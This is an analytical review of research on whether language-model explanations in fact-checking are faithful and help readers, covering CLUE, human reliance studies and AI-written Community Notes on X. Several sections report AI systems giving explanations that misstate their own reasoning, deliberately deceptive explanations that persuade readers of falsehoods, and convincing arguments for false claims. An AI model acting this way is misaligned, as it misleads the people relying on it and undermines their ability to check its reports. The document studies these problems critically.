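A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs and give a different explanation each time. This complicates the assumption that the same predictions imply the same reasoning. It also means that a verdict that changes after an insertion might have changed without it. Researchers can deal with this variation fairly well by repeating each run or by making the model always choose its most probable next word, as Siegel and colleagues did in 2024.

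The tests also assume that a model treats similar inputs similarly. But removing a comma can change a model's answer, so an inserted word may change the answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Defenders of the tests can reply that the word still made the difference, so an explanation that attributes the answer to something else is misleading. This seems right, but it sets a demanding standard, because a justification would then have to report that a verdict depended on a comma, which few people would want.

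The last assumption is that separate parts of the input make separate contributions, so that deleting one part reveals its importance. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model may ignore the input and answer from its internal knowledge. In claim verification, the evidence-removal test is meant to detect exactly this. They accept that an unchanged answer can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, if the explanation attributed the answer to the deleted part. Their concern about unnatural inputs is harder to answer, since odd wording can make a model refuse or behave differently.

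Mayne and colleagues share some of these doubts. They criticise random insertions for producing implausible inputs, so they took their own question pairs from real data. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave prediction tests out of their discussion, so most of their argument does not apply directly to the positive results.

The two papers conflict over self-knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to how it reached that answer. The advantage of a model's own explanations over those of stronger models is evidence against the strongest version of this view, but weaker evidence that the explanations describe the actual process. A model might simply have stable tendencies that show in everything it writes, including its explanations, and an observer could use those tendencies to predict its answers.

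Parcalabescu and Frank raised a more general form of this doubt in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They argue that many such tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so they measure the model's self-consistency. A model could be consistent and still give reasons that have little to do with its internal workings.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people make decisions. But they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so their proposal still needs a way to detect unfaithful explanations. Existing tests can partly do this if researchers interpret them cautiously. A failure is evidence that an explanation does not match the model's behaviour, but a pass shows only that the changes tried revealed no mismatch, as Ding and colleagues state of their own test.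 Relying on a single test is also unwise, because Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that different measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially.

### Training for faithfulness

Researchers can also use these tests to train models. Cheah and colleagues rewarded a model when its explanation mentioned an inserted word or hint that had changed its answer, or left out one that had not. They balanced the two kinds of example, so a model that always or never mentioned the inserted text would earn the reward only half the time.

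The paper reports results for two trained models with 8 billion parameters each. For random words, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation reached 0.54 for one model and 0.40 for the other. For hints about the user's opinion, it reached 0.66 and 0.61. The paper also gives 0.66 and 0.61 for hints under a different kind of training, in which models learned only to answer whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one pair may be a mistake. Models trained in this simpler way learned to detect influential words but failed to mention them in their explanations.

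The improvement carried over to questions from other datasets, but hardly at all between the two kinds of insertion. One model trained on random words reached a correlation of 0.18 on hints. The other model showed no such effect, and training on hints had no such effect on random words. This suggests that the models mostly learned to mention the kind of influence they had trained on. A model that had learned to mention a user's opinion might still not mention that its verdict came from memory.

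The researchers also labelled the influential insertions before training and did not update the labels, some of which would have become outdated as training changed the model. Part of the higher score could come from the model's answers shifting to fit the old labels, and the paper does not report whether the answers became less accurate. The explanations also became shorter, which makes them less likely to mention something irrelevant but gives the reader less context.

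*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* trains the verdict instead of the explanation. Each training claim appears once with all its evidence and once without the sentences that settle it. Training minimises

−log *P*(*v*, *E* | *c*, *S*) − log *P*(not enough evidence, ∅ | *c*, *S* \ *E*),

where *c* is the claim, *S* the full set of sentences, *E* the ones that settle it and *v* the correct verdict. The first term rewards the right verdict with the right citations, and the second rewards abstaining and citing nothing once those sentences are gone. Annotators often mark only some of the relevant sentences, so the researchers had three language models look for others, and removed those that a majority had found. Otherwise, training would have penalised the model for using evidence that was still there.

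On four datasets, models trained in this way depended more on the evidence than models with ordinary training did. This is promising for claim verification, because the training targets justifications that cite evidence the verdict did not need. But the test measures almost exactly what the training rewarded. Researchers would also have to change what the evidence states to learn whether such a model uses the content of its evidence and not merely its presence.

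## Explaining the system's uncertainty when sources disagree

A justification normally argues for one verdict, even when the documents it draws on disagree. *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims* (Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a claim that vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19. Annotators labelled one study as refuting the claim. It covered 51 countries and found no correlation between vitamin D levels and rates of recovery or death. They labelled another study as supporting the claim. In that study, the predicted rate of positive tests was 21.6% among people who probably lacked vitamin D and 12.2% among people who probably had enough.

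If a system returns "supported" with 73% certainty, the reader knows to be careful but not what to check. The figure could be the same whether two studies contradicted each other, both were vague, or the model had drawn on information stored in its weights. It would be more useful to tell the reader that one study measured how patients fared and the other measured who tested positive, so both could be right.

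Hedges such as "I'm not sure" may also fail to reflect the model's state. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing how a situation was framed shifted models' reports about themselves, even though the models' functional state stayed the same.

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, which explains a model's uncertainty in writing. CLUE takes a claim and two or more documents, measures how uncertain the model is, looks for passages that agree or conflict, and has the model write about them.

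### Measuring how divided the model is

CLUE starts from the probabilities *P*(*v*) that the model gives to three verdicts: supported, refuted and neutral. Predictive entropy combines them into one number:

*u* = −Σ<sub>v</sub> *P*(*v*) log *P*(*v*).

With natural logarithms, *u* is 0 when one verdict has all the probability and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely.

| Case | Supported | Refuted | Neutral | Entropy |
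|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Divided | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| 73% certain, rival is "refuted" | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 73% certain, rival is "neutral" | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The two cases of 73% certainty have the same entropy, although a rival verdict of "refuted" suggests conflicting evidence and "neutral" suggests too little evidence. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is, but not why. It also doesn't measure whether the verdict is right, since a model can be very certain of a wrong verdict.

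### Finding passages that agree or conflict

CLUE finds the relevant passages with a method that Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) developed for smaller models in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights. CLUE picks the head in the last layer that contributed most to the verdict. It treats the attention between a word in one text and a word in another, averaged over both directions, as the strength of the link between them.

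It does this for the claim and each document, and for the two documents with each other. The Louvain algorithm then groups strongly linked words. Neighbouring words in a group form a span, and each result is a pair of spans from different texts, called a span interaction. The weights show that two spans are connected but not how, so GPT-4o reads the claim and documents and labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

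The spans are often too short to be informative. Sun and colleagues checked 150 pairs by hand and found that 35 contained an incomplete or vague span, such as "D" for "vitamin D", or "is not". In the COVID-19 example, a pair linking "vitamin D" in one study to "vitamin D" in the other would not show the difference in what the two studies measured.

GPT-4o labelled 86% of the 150 pairs correctly. Of its 21 mistakes, 13 appeared in the final explanations. Replacing GPT-4o with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 made the explanations about a quarter less faithful by the paper's measure, which the researchers call a small drop. Even when GPT-4o correctly labels two passages as disagreeing, this does not show that the model being explained treated them as disagreeing.

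The selection also relies on the head that contributed most to the verdict, and CLUE does not test at this stage whether a pair of spans made the model more or less certain.

### Guiding the text

CLUE's prompt contains the three highest-ranked pairs, their labels and three worked examples. The model writes its verdict, then explains how each pair affects its confidence. The printed prompt does not include the entropy, so the model has to explain its uncertainty without a measure of how large it was. Because the verdict comes first, the explanation can at best describe what led to that verdict.

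A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention. In 100 heads, it multiplies the attention to everything outside the selected spans by 0.01, then rescales the weights so they again sum to 1. A head that gave the selected spans 20% of its attention would now give them about 96%. The researchers chose these heads by switching off each head in turn on 300 examples and measuring how much the entropy changed, so this step does target uncertainty. But steering is already active when the model writes its verdict, so it could alter the verdict that the text is supposed to explain.

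### Testing the explanations

Sun and colleagues tested CLUE on 600 examples from each of two datasets. One is Sarrouti and colleagues' HealthVer, which has 14,330 pairs of a COVID-19 claim from web searches and a statement from a scientific abstract. Its annotators could label a claim as supported if the evidence supported one part of it and left the rest open, or as refuted if the evidence refuted one part and left the rest open. Two documents can therefore have opposite labels for the same claim without disagreeing, because they may address different parts of it.

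*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRUID, a dataset that is closer to everyday fact-checking. It contains 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources and 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary web searches, but each claim also comes with the fact-checker's own summary, which would not exist for a new claim.

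To measure faithfulness, the researchers adapted the correlation test of Siegel and colleagues. They measure an inserted word's influence by the change in entropy,

Δ = |*u*(before) − *u*(after)|,

instead of the shift in the verdict probabilities. The score is still the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it. Twelve insertions per example gave 7,200 for each dataset.

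This version of the test can miss a complete reversal of the verdict. If a word changes the most likely verdict from "supported" to "refuted", but the top probability stays at 0.90 and the other two stay at 0.05, the entropy does not change and the test would count that word as having no influence. This makes sense for an explanation of uncertainty, but a good score is therefore weak evidence that the text explains the verdict.

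| Model and dataset | Plain prompt | CLUE, prompt only | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

The plain prompt asked the model to find the important passages itself. Its negative scores mean that the explanations mentioned influential words less often than unimportant ones. CLUE scored higher every time, but about 60% of the average gain from steering was the rise from a negative score to zero, the score of a text unrelated to the uncertainty.

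A correlation of 0.1 is very small. Its square is 0.01, so the change in entropy accounts for about 1% of the variation in whether the text mentions a word. Sun and colleagues give a more favourable estimate, in which each 0.01 of correlation adds about one percentage point to the chance of mentioning an influential word. A correlation of 0.1 could then mean that the text mentions 55% of the more influential words and 45% of the others. But this assumes that the text mentions about half of all inserted words. If it mentioned only 5%, the same correlation would mean a gap of about four percentage points.

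With steering, four of the six scores differed significantly from zero, and the other two were among the three scores on HealthVer. The calculation probably overstates the scores' significance, because it treats the 7,200 insertions as independent even though each example supplied twelve of them.

The choice of model seems to matter as much as the method. On HealthVer, a small model trained to reason at length scored 0.12 with the plain prompt, higher than any result in the table, and 0.18 with CLUE and steering. Giving Qwen2.5 three documents instead of two raised its score from −0.028 to 0.08 with the plain prompt and from 0.033 to 0.13 with steering. CLUE still helped in these tests, but by much less than the comparison on DRUID suggests.

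The explanations also left out many of the pairs they were supposed to discuss and added others. In the main experiments, they covered at most 44% of the selected pairs, and as few as 8% for OLMo without steering. In the case with 44% coverage, 53% of the pairs they mentioned were not among those selected. The reasoning model covered up to 67%, but 64% of the pairs it mentioned had not been selected. A reader could not tell which passages came from the analysis of the model's attention and which the model had added while writing.

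### What people thought of the texts

Twelve people ranked the three kinds of explanation for 40 claims. The paper reports that they ranked a CLUE text first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion, and the plain-prompt text 24% to 34%. These figures appear to combine the two versions of CLUE, in which case CLUE would come first about two thirds of the time by chance. The average ranks, where 1 is best and 3 is worst, show how close the results were:

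| Criterion | Plain prompt | CLUE, prompt only | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Overall quality | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| Overall quality, HealthVer | 2.03 | 1.92 | 2.03 |
| Overall quality, DRUID | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.82 |

The raters also rarely agreed. In 16 of 20 comparisons, their agreement was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

Sun and colleagues see a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, because steering produced more faithful texts but people ranked the prompt-only version slightly higher for overall quality. They suggest that steering ties the text too closely to broken spans, which makes it read less naturally. But the difference is less than 0.02 of a rank, and on DRUID people preferred the steered texts, which were also more faithful. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic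 Evaluation Framework* (2024) provides somewhat better evidence for a trade-off. Pairs of spans were a closer match than single highlighted words to the passages that human annotators had marked, but they did worse on a test of whether the highlighted material included everything the model needed.

This study did not compare CLUE's texts with a percentage alone. *Show me the evidence* (2026) later used such texts in an experiment where readers had to accept or reject a system's verdict.

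### Is attention a good guide?

CLUE's explanation of the uncertainty depends on attention weights identifying the passages that mattered. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested this on their original method, with mixed results. Keeping only the selected spans often preserved the model's prediction. But random-phrase baselines did better on the opposite test, in which deleting the chosen words should make the model less confident.

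Some of the same researchers then tested the signal more directly in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025), using questions whose answers reveal their source. For example, a model that has learned that Newport County football club is based in Newport receives a document saying the club is based in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the document, and if it answers "Newport", it used its memory. Good highlights should let an observer tell these cases apart.

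Weights from the most influential head in the last layer, the signal CLUE uses, left about 91% of the uncertainty over whether the answer came from the document or from memory. When two long documents gave conflicting answers, which is the situation CLUE is meant to explain, the weights also tended to point to the earlier one, even if the model had taken its answer from the later one. The models were small and the questions simple, so the figures may not carry over to verdicts on claims, but they are good reason to distrust the spans CLUE selects.

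The same paper proposes an alternative, MechLight, which searches every layer for the head that most favours the chosen answer over its rival. MechLight removed about 17% of the uncertainty in cases like Newport and 25% when there were two documents, which is better but still leaves most of the uncertainty. It also chooses the head according to the answer's source, which may make the sources easier to tell apart. It still displays attention weights, which the researchers acknowledge do not guarantee that information flowed from the attended words to the answer.

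### What remains unexplained

CLUE requires access to a model's verdict probabilities and attention weights, so it can't explain the uncertainty of a closed model such as GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can label the pairs. For open models, CLUE added only about two seconds to the 15 that a plain explanation took.

It also covers only uncertainty from agreement and conflict among the supplied texts. Hagström and colleagues found that half of the texts retrieved for DRUID took no clear stance or were insufficient to settle the claim. A system that looks for conflict in such material could easily present a gap in the evidence as a disagreement. Uncertainty can also come from conflict between the texts and what the model learned in training. If both documents refute a claim that training has made the model likely to accept, the verdict probabilities may be divided even though the documents agree, and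 no pair of spans could show why.

In a 2026 thesis, Sun, who led the work on CLUE, acknowledges most of these problems. Broken spans carry over into the explanations, common highlighting methods often fail to reveal where an answer came from, and the trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility persists. Sun proposes explanations that state whether the model drew on the documents or on its memory, and how a conflict between them affected its certainty. This would require a reliable internal signal of which source the model used. Sun leaves finding one to future work, so the main objections to CLUE still stand.

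A system can also report disagreement without looking inside the model. The Tribunal, built by Pavlíček and colleagues, returns the verdict "conflicting evidence" when checked findings both support and refute part of the claim and nothing resolves the difference. It must then cite both sides. A language model adds an explanation but cannot change the verdict or the citations. A reader can check this verdict by opening the cited passages, because it describes a conflict in the evidence instead of explaining a probability, but the Tribunal almost never returned it.

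## Measuring what explanations do to readers' judgement

A faithful explanation may still not help its reader. Sun treats utility, the degree to which an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do, as separate from faithfulness. Professional fact-checkers have to decide whether a verdict is fit to publish, and they have fairly specific ideas about what would help.

### What fact-checkers asked for

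For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents for about an hour each in June and July 2024. The interviewees described a recent check, the software they used and what they needed to know about its output. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes. The last two interviews produced no new themes.

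Nine of the ten wanted an account of the process, including which terms a system had searched for, which sources it had checked and why it rated them relevant. Nine wanted to verify the output against specific evidence, and nine wanted enough detail to repeat the check. Some avoided paid tools because their readers could not use them to repeat the check. Eight wanted to know why a system was uncertain. Some of them had used several AI tools to resolve conflicting scores.

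Most current systems fall well short of this. Fact-checkers look for primary sources, such as court documents and official statistics, while automated systems tend to search Wikipedia, news articles and existing fact-checks. When fact-checkers can't find enough evidence, they contact an expert, and to do that they need to know what is missing.

Only three people raised faithfulness, which is surprising, since an account of a process that did not happen is worthless. But one American journalist said she would click through to every source and use the content if the sources confirmed it. How the model reached its verdict hardly matters for her purposes, because she checks the claim again herself.

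The sample was small, the interviews were all in English, and people can be wrong about what would help them. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which written explanations helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists, so results from one group may not apply to the other.

### An experiment with right and wrong verdicts

*Show me the evidence*, a January 2026 paper with the same lead author, tested explanations on 208 non-experts. Each person saw eight claims from the DRUID dataset, each with a verdict from a 14-billion-parameter model, a certainty percentage and two documents they could open with one click. Half of the verdicts were wrong, whereas the test of ExFaKT's traces included no wrong verdicts.

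One group also received an explanation of the verdict, and another received an explanation of the model's uncertainty, written with CLUE. A third group got only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. People had five minutes per claim to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". The researchers had originally asked whether the claim was true, but in trial sessions people read the documents and largely ignored the system.

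| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right verdicts | 76% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% | 64% |

People were about twice as likely to accept a correct verdict as an incorrect one. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, and the gap between the two acceptance rates was 37 to 39 percentage points in every group. The study could have missed a small effect, because the researchers chose the number of participants to detect a medium one.

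People nevertheless rated the explanations of the verdict as more useful than the bare restatement (5.1 against 4.7 out of 7). A developer relying on such ratings would have concluded that the explanations improved decisions, but the experiment found no improvement.

The explanations led people to read less. The researchers suggest that the text often seemed sufficient, alone or with one document. This did no measurable harm here, but it could if an explanation left out a passage that contradicted the verdict.

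The researchers conclude that access to the evidence let people evaluate the system successfully. This is plausible, since people reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen, and only three of the 208 participants never opened one. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much worse people would have done without them.

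The study also made the documents unusually easy to use, with only two per claim, shown in the same window as the verdict. The researchers removed source names and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a website, which is a large part of a fact-checker's work. Many participants tried to guess the sources anyway, and some took statistics as a sign of quality.

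The researchers also edited the explanations for consistent structure and similar length, and added required information that the model had left out. A working system would produce less tidy texts. Even the edited explanations had faults. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it, and a document's headline stated that a professor had *not* said this. The uncertainty explanation first cited the headline as contradicting the claim, then cited a fragment of it, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as agreeing with the claim. Sun and colleagues had found the same problem of broken spans in CLUE.

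The certainty percentages didn't help either. People accepted 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, but the researchers had balanced the claims so that both kinds were wrong equally often. Some of the low figures were also confusing, because when there are only two possible verdicts, "False, with 31% certainty" seems to imply that the claim is probably true. The figure came from the entropy of the model's output and did not mean that.

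### When explanations mislead

Earlier experiments were much less reassuring. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool one another. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of them correctly. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong.

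| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | – |

Explanations saved a lot of time, as traces had in the ExFaKT study. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who saw only the claim. Across all claims, people shown explanations were right 74% of the time and people shown passages 73%. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every ChatGPT verdict.

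These averages depend on how often the system is right. Compared with passages, explanations raised readers' accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when ChatGPT was wrong. If readers kept behaving this way, explanations would lead to more correct judgements than passages whenever the system was right more than about 70% of the time. That favours explanations from today's better systems, but readers would be less likely to catch the remaining errors than with passages.

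Presenting arguments for both sides reduced the harm from wrong explanations but also removed much of the benefit of right ones. ChatGPT could write a good argument for a false claim. Its argument that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager stated this rank as fact, although the correct rank is fifth.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. For false headlines, a label of "true" alone raised belief by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding reasons raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a label of "false" alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding reasons lowered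 it by another 0.72.

Wrong labels were more persuasive when they came with explanations. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less susceptible to this effect. For false headlines, explanations whose logic did not support the label were less persuasive, which suggests readers noticed some bad arguments.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. This may partly be because honest feedback often agreed with what people already believed, which left less room for change. The results for headlines seem more reliable than those for a second set of statements, about trivia. One trivia example in the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

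*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of a related task, had similar results. Participants checked facts, 30% of them wrong, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. They detected fewer errors with a language model's explanation than with the full article. With three retrieved passages, they did about as well as with the article and took less time. The model was prompted to justify the extracted answer, but for some wrong answers it explained why they were wrong, so a model that always followed the prompt might have misled people more.

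### Why the results differ

None of these studies varied the possible causes one at a time, so any explanation of the difference is partly conjecture. Danry and colleagues gave people no documents to open, which may explain much of it. But Si and colleagues gave one group both passages and an explanation, and that group still agreed with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts 57% of the time.

Those readers had a harder task because they were given ten passages averaging 188 words each, and for nearly a fifth of the claims the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence. The claims were also designed to deceive. People who saw only the claim were wrong on 51% of those ChatGPT misjudged, so ChatGPT's explanation can't account for the whole 57%.

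The 2026 paper suggests that its explanations were safer because they pointed to specific parts of the evidence, which made misreadings easier to spot. Some participants reported catching errors this way. However, participants in the 2023 study often cited quotations from the passages as a reason they found an explanation convincing, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Quoting evidence probably helps only readers who check the quotation, and one-click access makes checking more likely.

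Readers use links to outside pages much less. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding sources to a model's answers made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. Yet people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, according to *Show me the evidence*, so the sources may have worked partly by looking credible. The researchers had checked that the sources were good, and they warn that low-quality sources or broken links would presumably not help.

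The answer options can also affect the results. Unsure participants in 2023 had to guess true or false, and about half of their guesses would match a wrong verdict. In 2026, unsure participants could choose "Do more research", which counted as not accepting the verdict. This could make people look better at detecting errors when they were only being more cautious. To tell the difference, we also need to know how often they rejected correct verdicts.

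### Trust and well-placed trust

Trust is a belief about a system, and reliance is what a person does with its output. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, keep the two apart and measure reliance with two error rates. Applied to verdicts, they are:

overreliance = wrong verdicts accepted / all wrong verdicts

under-reliance = right verdicts rejected / all right verdicts.

If a reader accepts or rejects verdicts without regard to whether they are right, the share of wrong verdicts accepted and the share of correct verdicts rejected add up to 100%, however trusting or suspicious the reader is. Better judgement lowers this sum, while more caution alone reduces the first error and increases the second.

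| Reader | Wrong verdicts accepted | Right verdicts rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Si and colleagues, explanation only | 65% | 13% | 78% |
| Si and colleagues, passages and explanation | 57% | 13% | 70% |
| *Show me the evidence*, verdict explained | 39% | 24% | 63% |
| *Show me the evidence*, uncertainty explained | 32% | 29% | 61% |
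| *Show me the evidence*, no explanation | 36% | 27% | 63% |

The 2026 participants were more cautious, since they rejected about twice as many correct verdicts. But their sums were also lower, so caution doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The comparison is rough because the claims, models and choices all differed.

The sum weights both errors equally, but one may be worse than the other. A newsroom would probably rather repeat a check than publish a false verdict. Any report of results should therefore give the two rates separately, along with how often the system was right.

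To measure reliance, Srinivasan and Thomason ask people for their own answer before showing the system's. They count only the cases where the two differ, because someone who already believed a false claim has not relied on the system by continuing to believe it. Neither study in the table asked for a judgement in advance.

Participants also reported their trust after every problem. Doctors working with a simulated diagnostic assistant accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Giving people reasons for the advice when their trust was low, and reasons against it when their trust was high, reduced these errors by up to 38%. The researchers had to ask people about their trust each time because they could not infer it accurately from behaviour.

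In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the system more also accepted more of its verdicts (a correlation of 0.43) and used the documents less (−0.29). People reported their trust only at the end, so agreeing with the system could have increased their trust, as well as the reverse. Within each of the three groups, the paper reports negative correlations between trust and agreement. The groups did not differ in average trust, so these are hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation and may be a sign error.

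### Machine-written notes on X

The largest public use of machine-written fact-checks is probably Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes with sources on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to submit notes, which are rated the same way and carry an AI label on the rating form.

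The share of Community Notes written by AI has grown quickly. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 AI notes up to March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes written since September. The publication Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single program, the Community Writer, accounted for 52% of displayed notes and 55% of their views in June. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which released the program.

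The AI programs' notes also seem to add to those people write. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had notes only from AI programs and 30% only from people. The number of notes displayed per day was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before AI programs joined.

It is harder to say whether AI notes are better. The R Street Institute reports that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Part of this gap may come from the choice of posts, because AI programs can write only about posts that users have flagged in some way, while people can write about any post.

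Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes that their program posted from November 2025 to January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The AI notes were at a disadvantage because they tended to arrive later and collected fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for the human notes. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes on a 100-point scale. This difference shrank towards both political extremes, especially on the right.

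When the same person had rated both kinds of note on a post, the ratings were equal in 71% of comparisons, the AI note did better in 16%, and the human note did better in 13%. Critical raters were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary than a human one (37% against 26%), often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

All of these figures measure approval, and a note can win approval from both political sides and still be wrong, just as explanations in laboratory studies can be convincing but wrong. The Community Writer selects for approval at every stage. Its writing model was trained on notes that raters had found helpful, a second model filters out drafts that raters are unlikely to approve, and a third can delete a note after as few as three ratings. This should remove many bad notes, but it could also favour errors that raters don't notice.

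Li and Bakker's data measure accuracy only indirectly, through the "incorrect" tag, which critical raters gave to AI and human notes at similar rates (24.0% and 22.6%). Miller and colleagues cite stronger evidence, a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but it predates AI-written notes. Researchers could repeat that check on AI notes, including those that raters rejected, to measure how often raters accept inaccurate notes and reject accurate ones.
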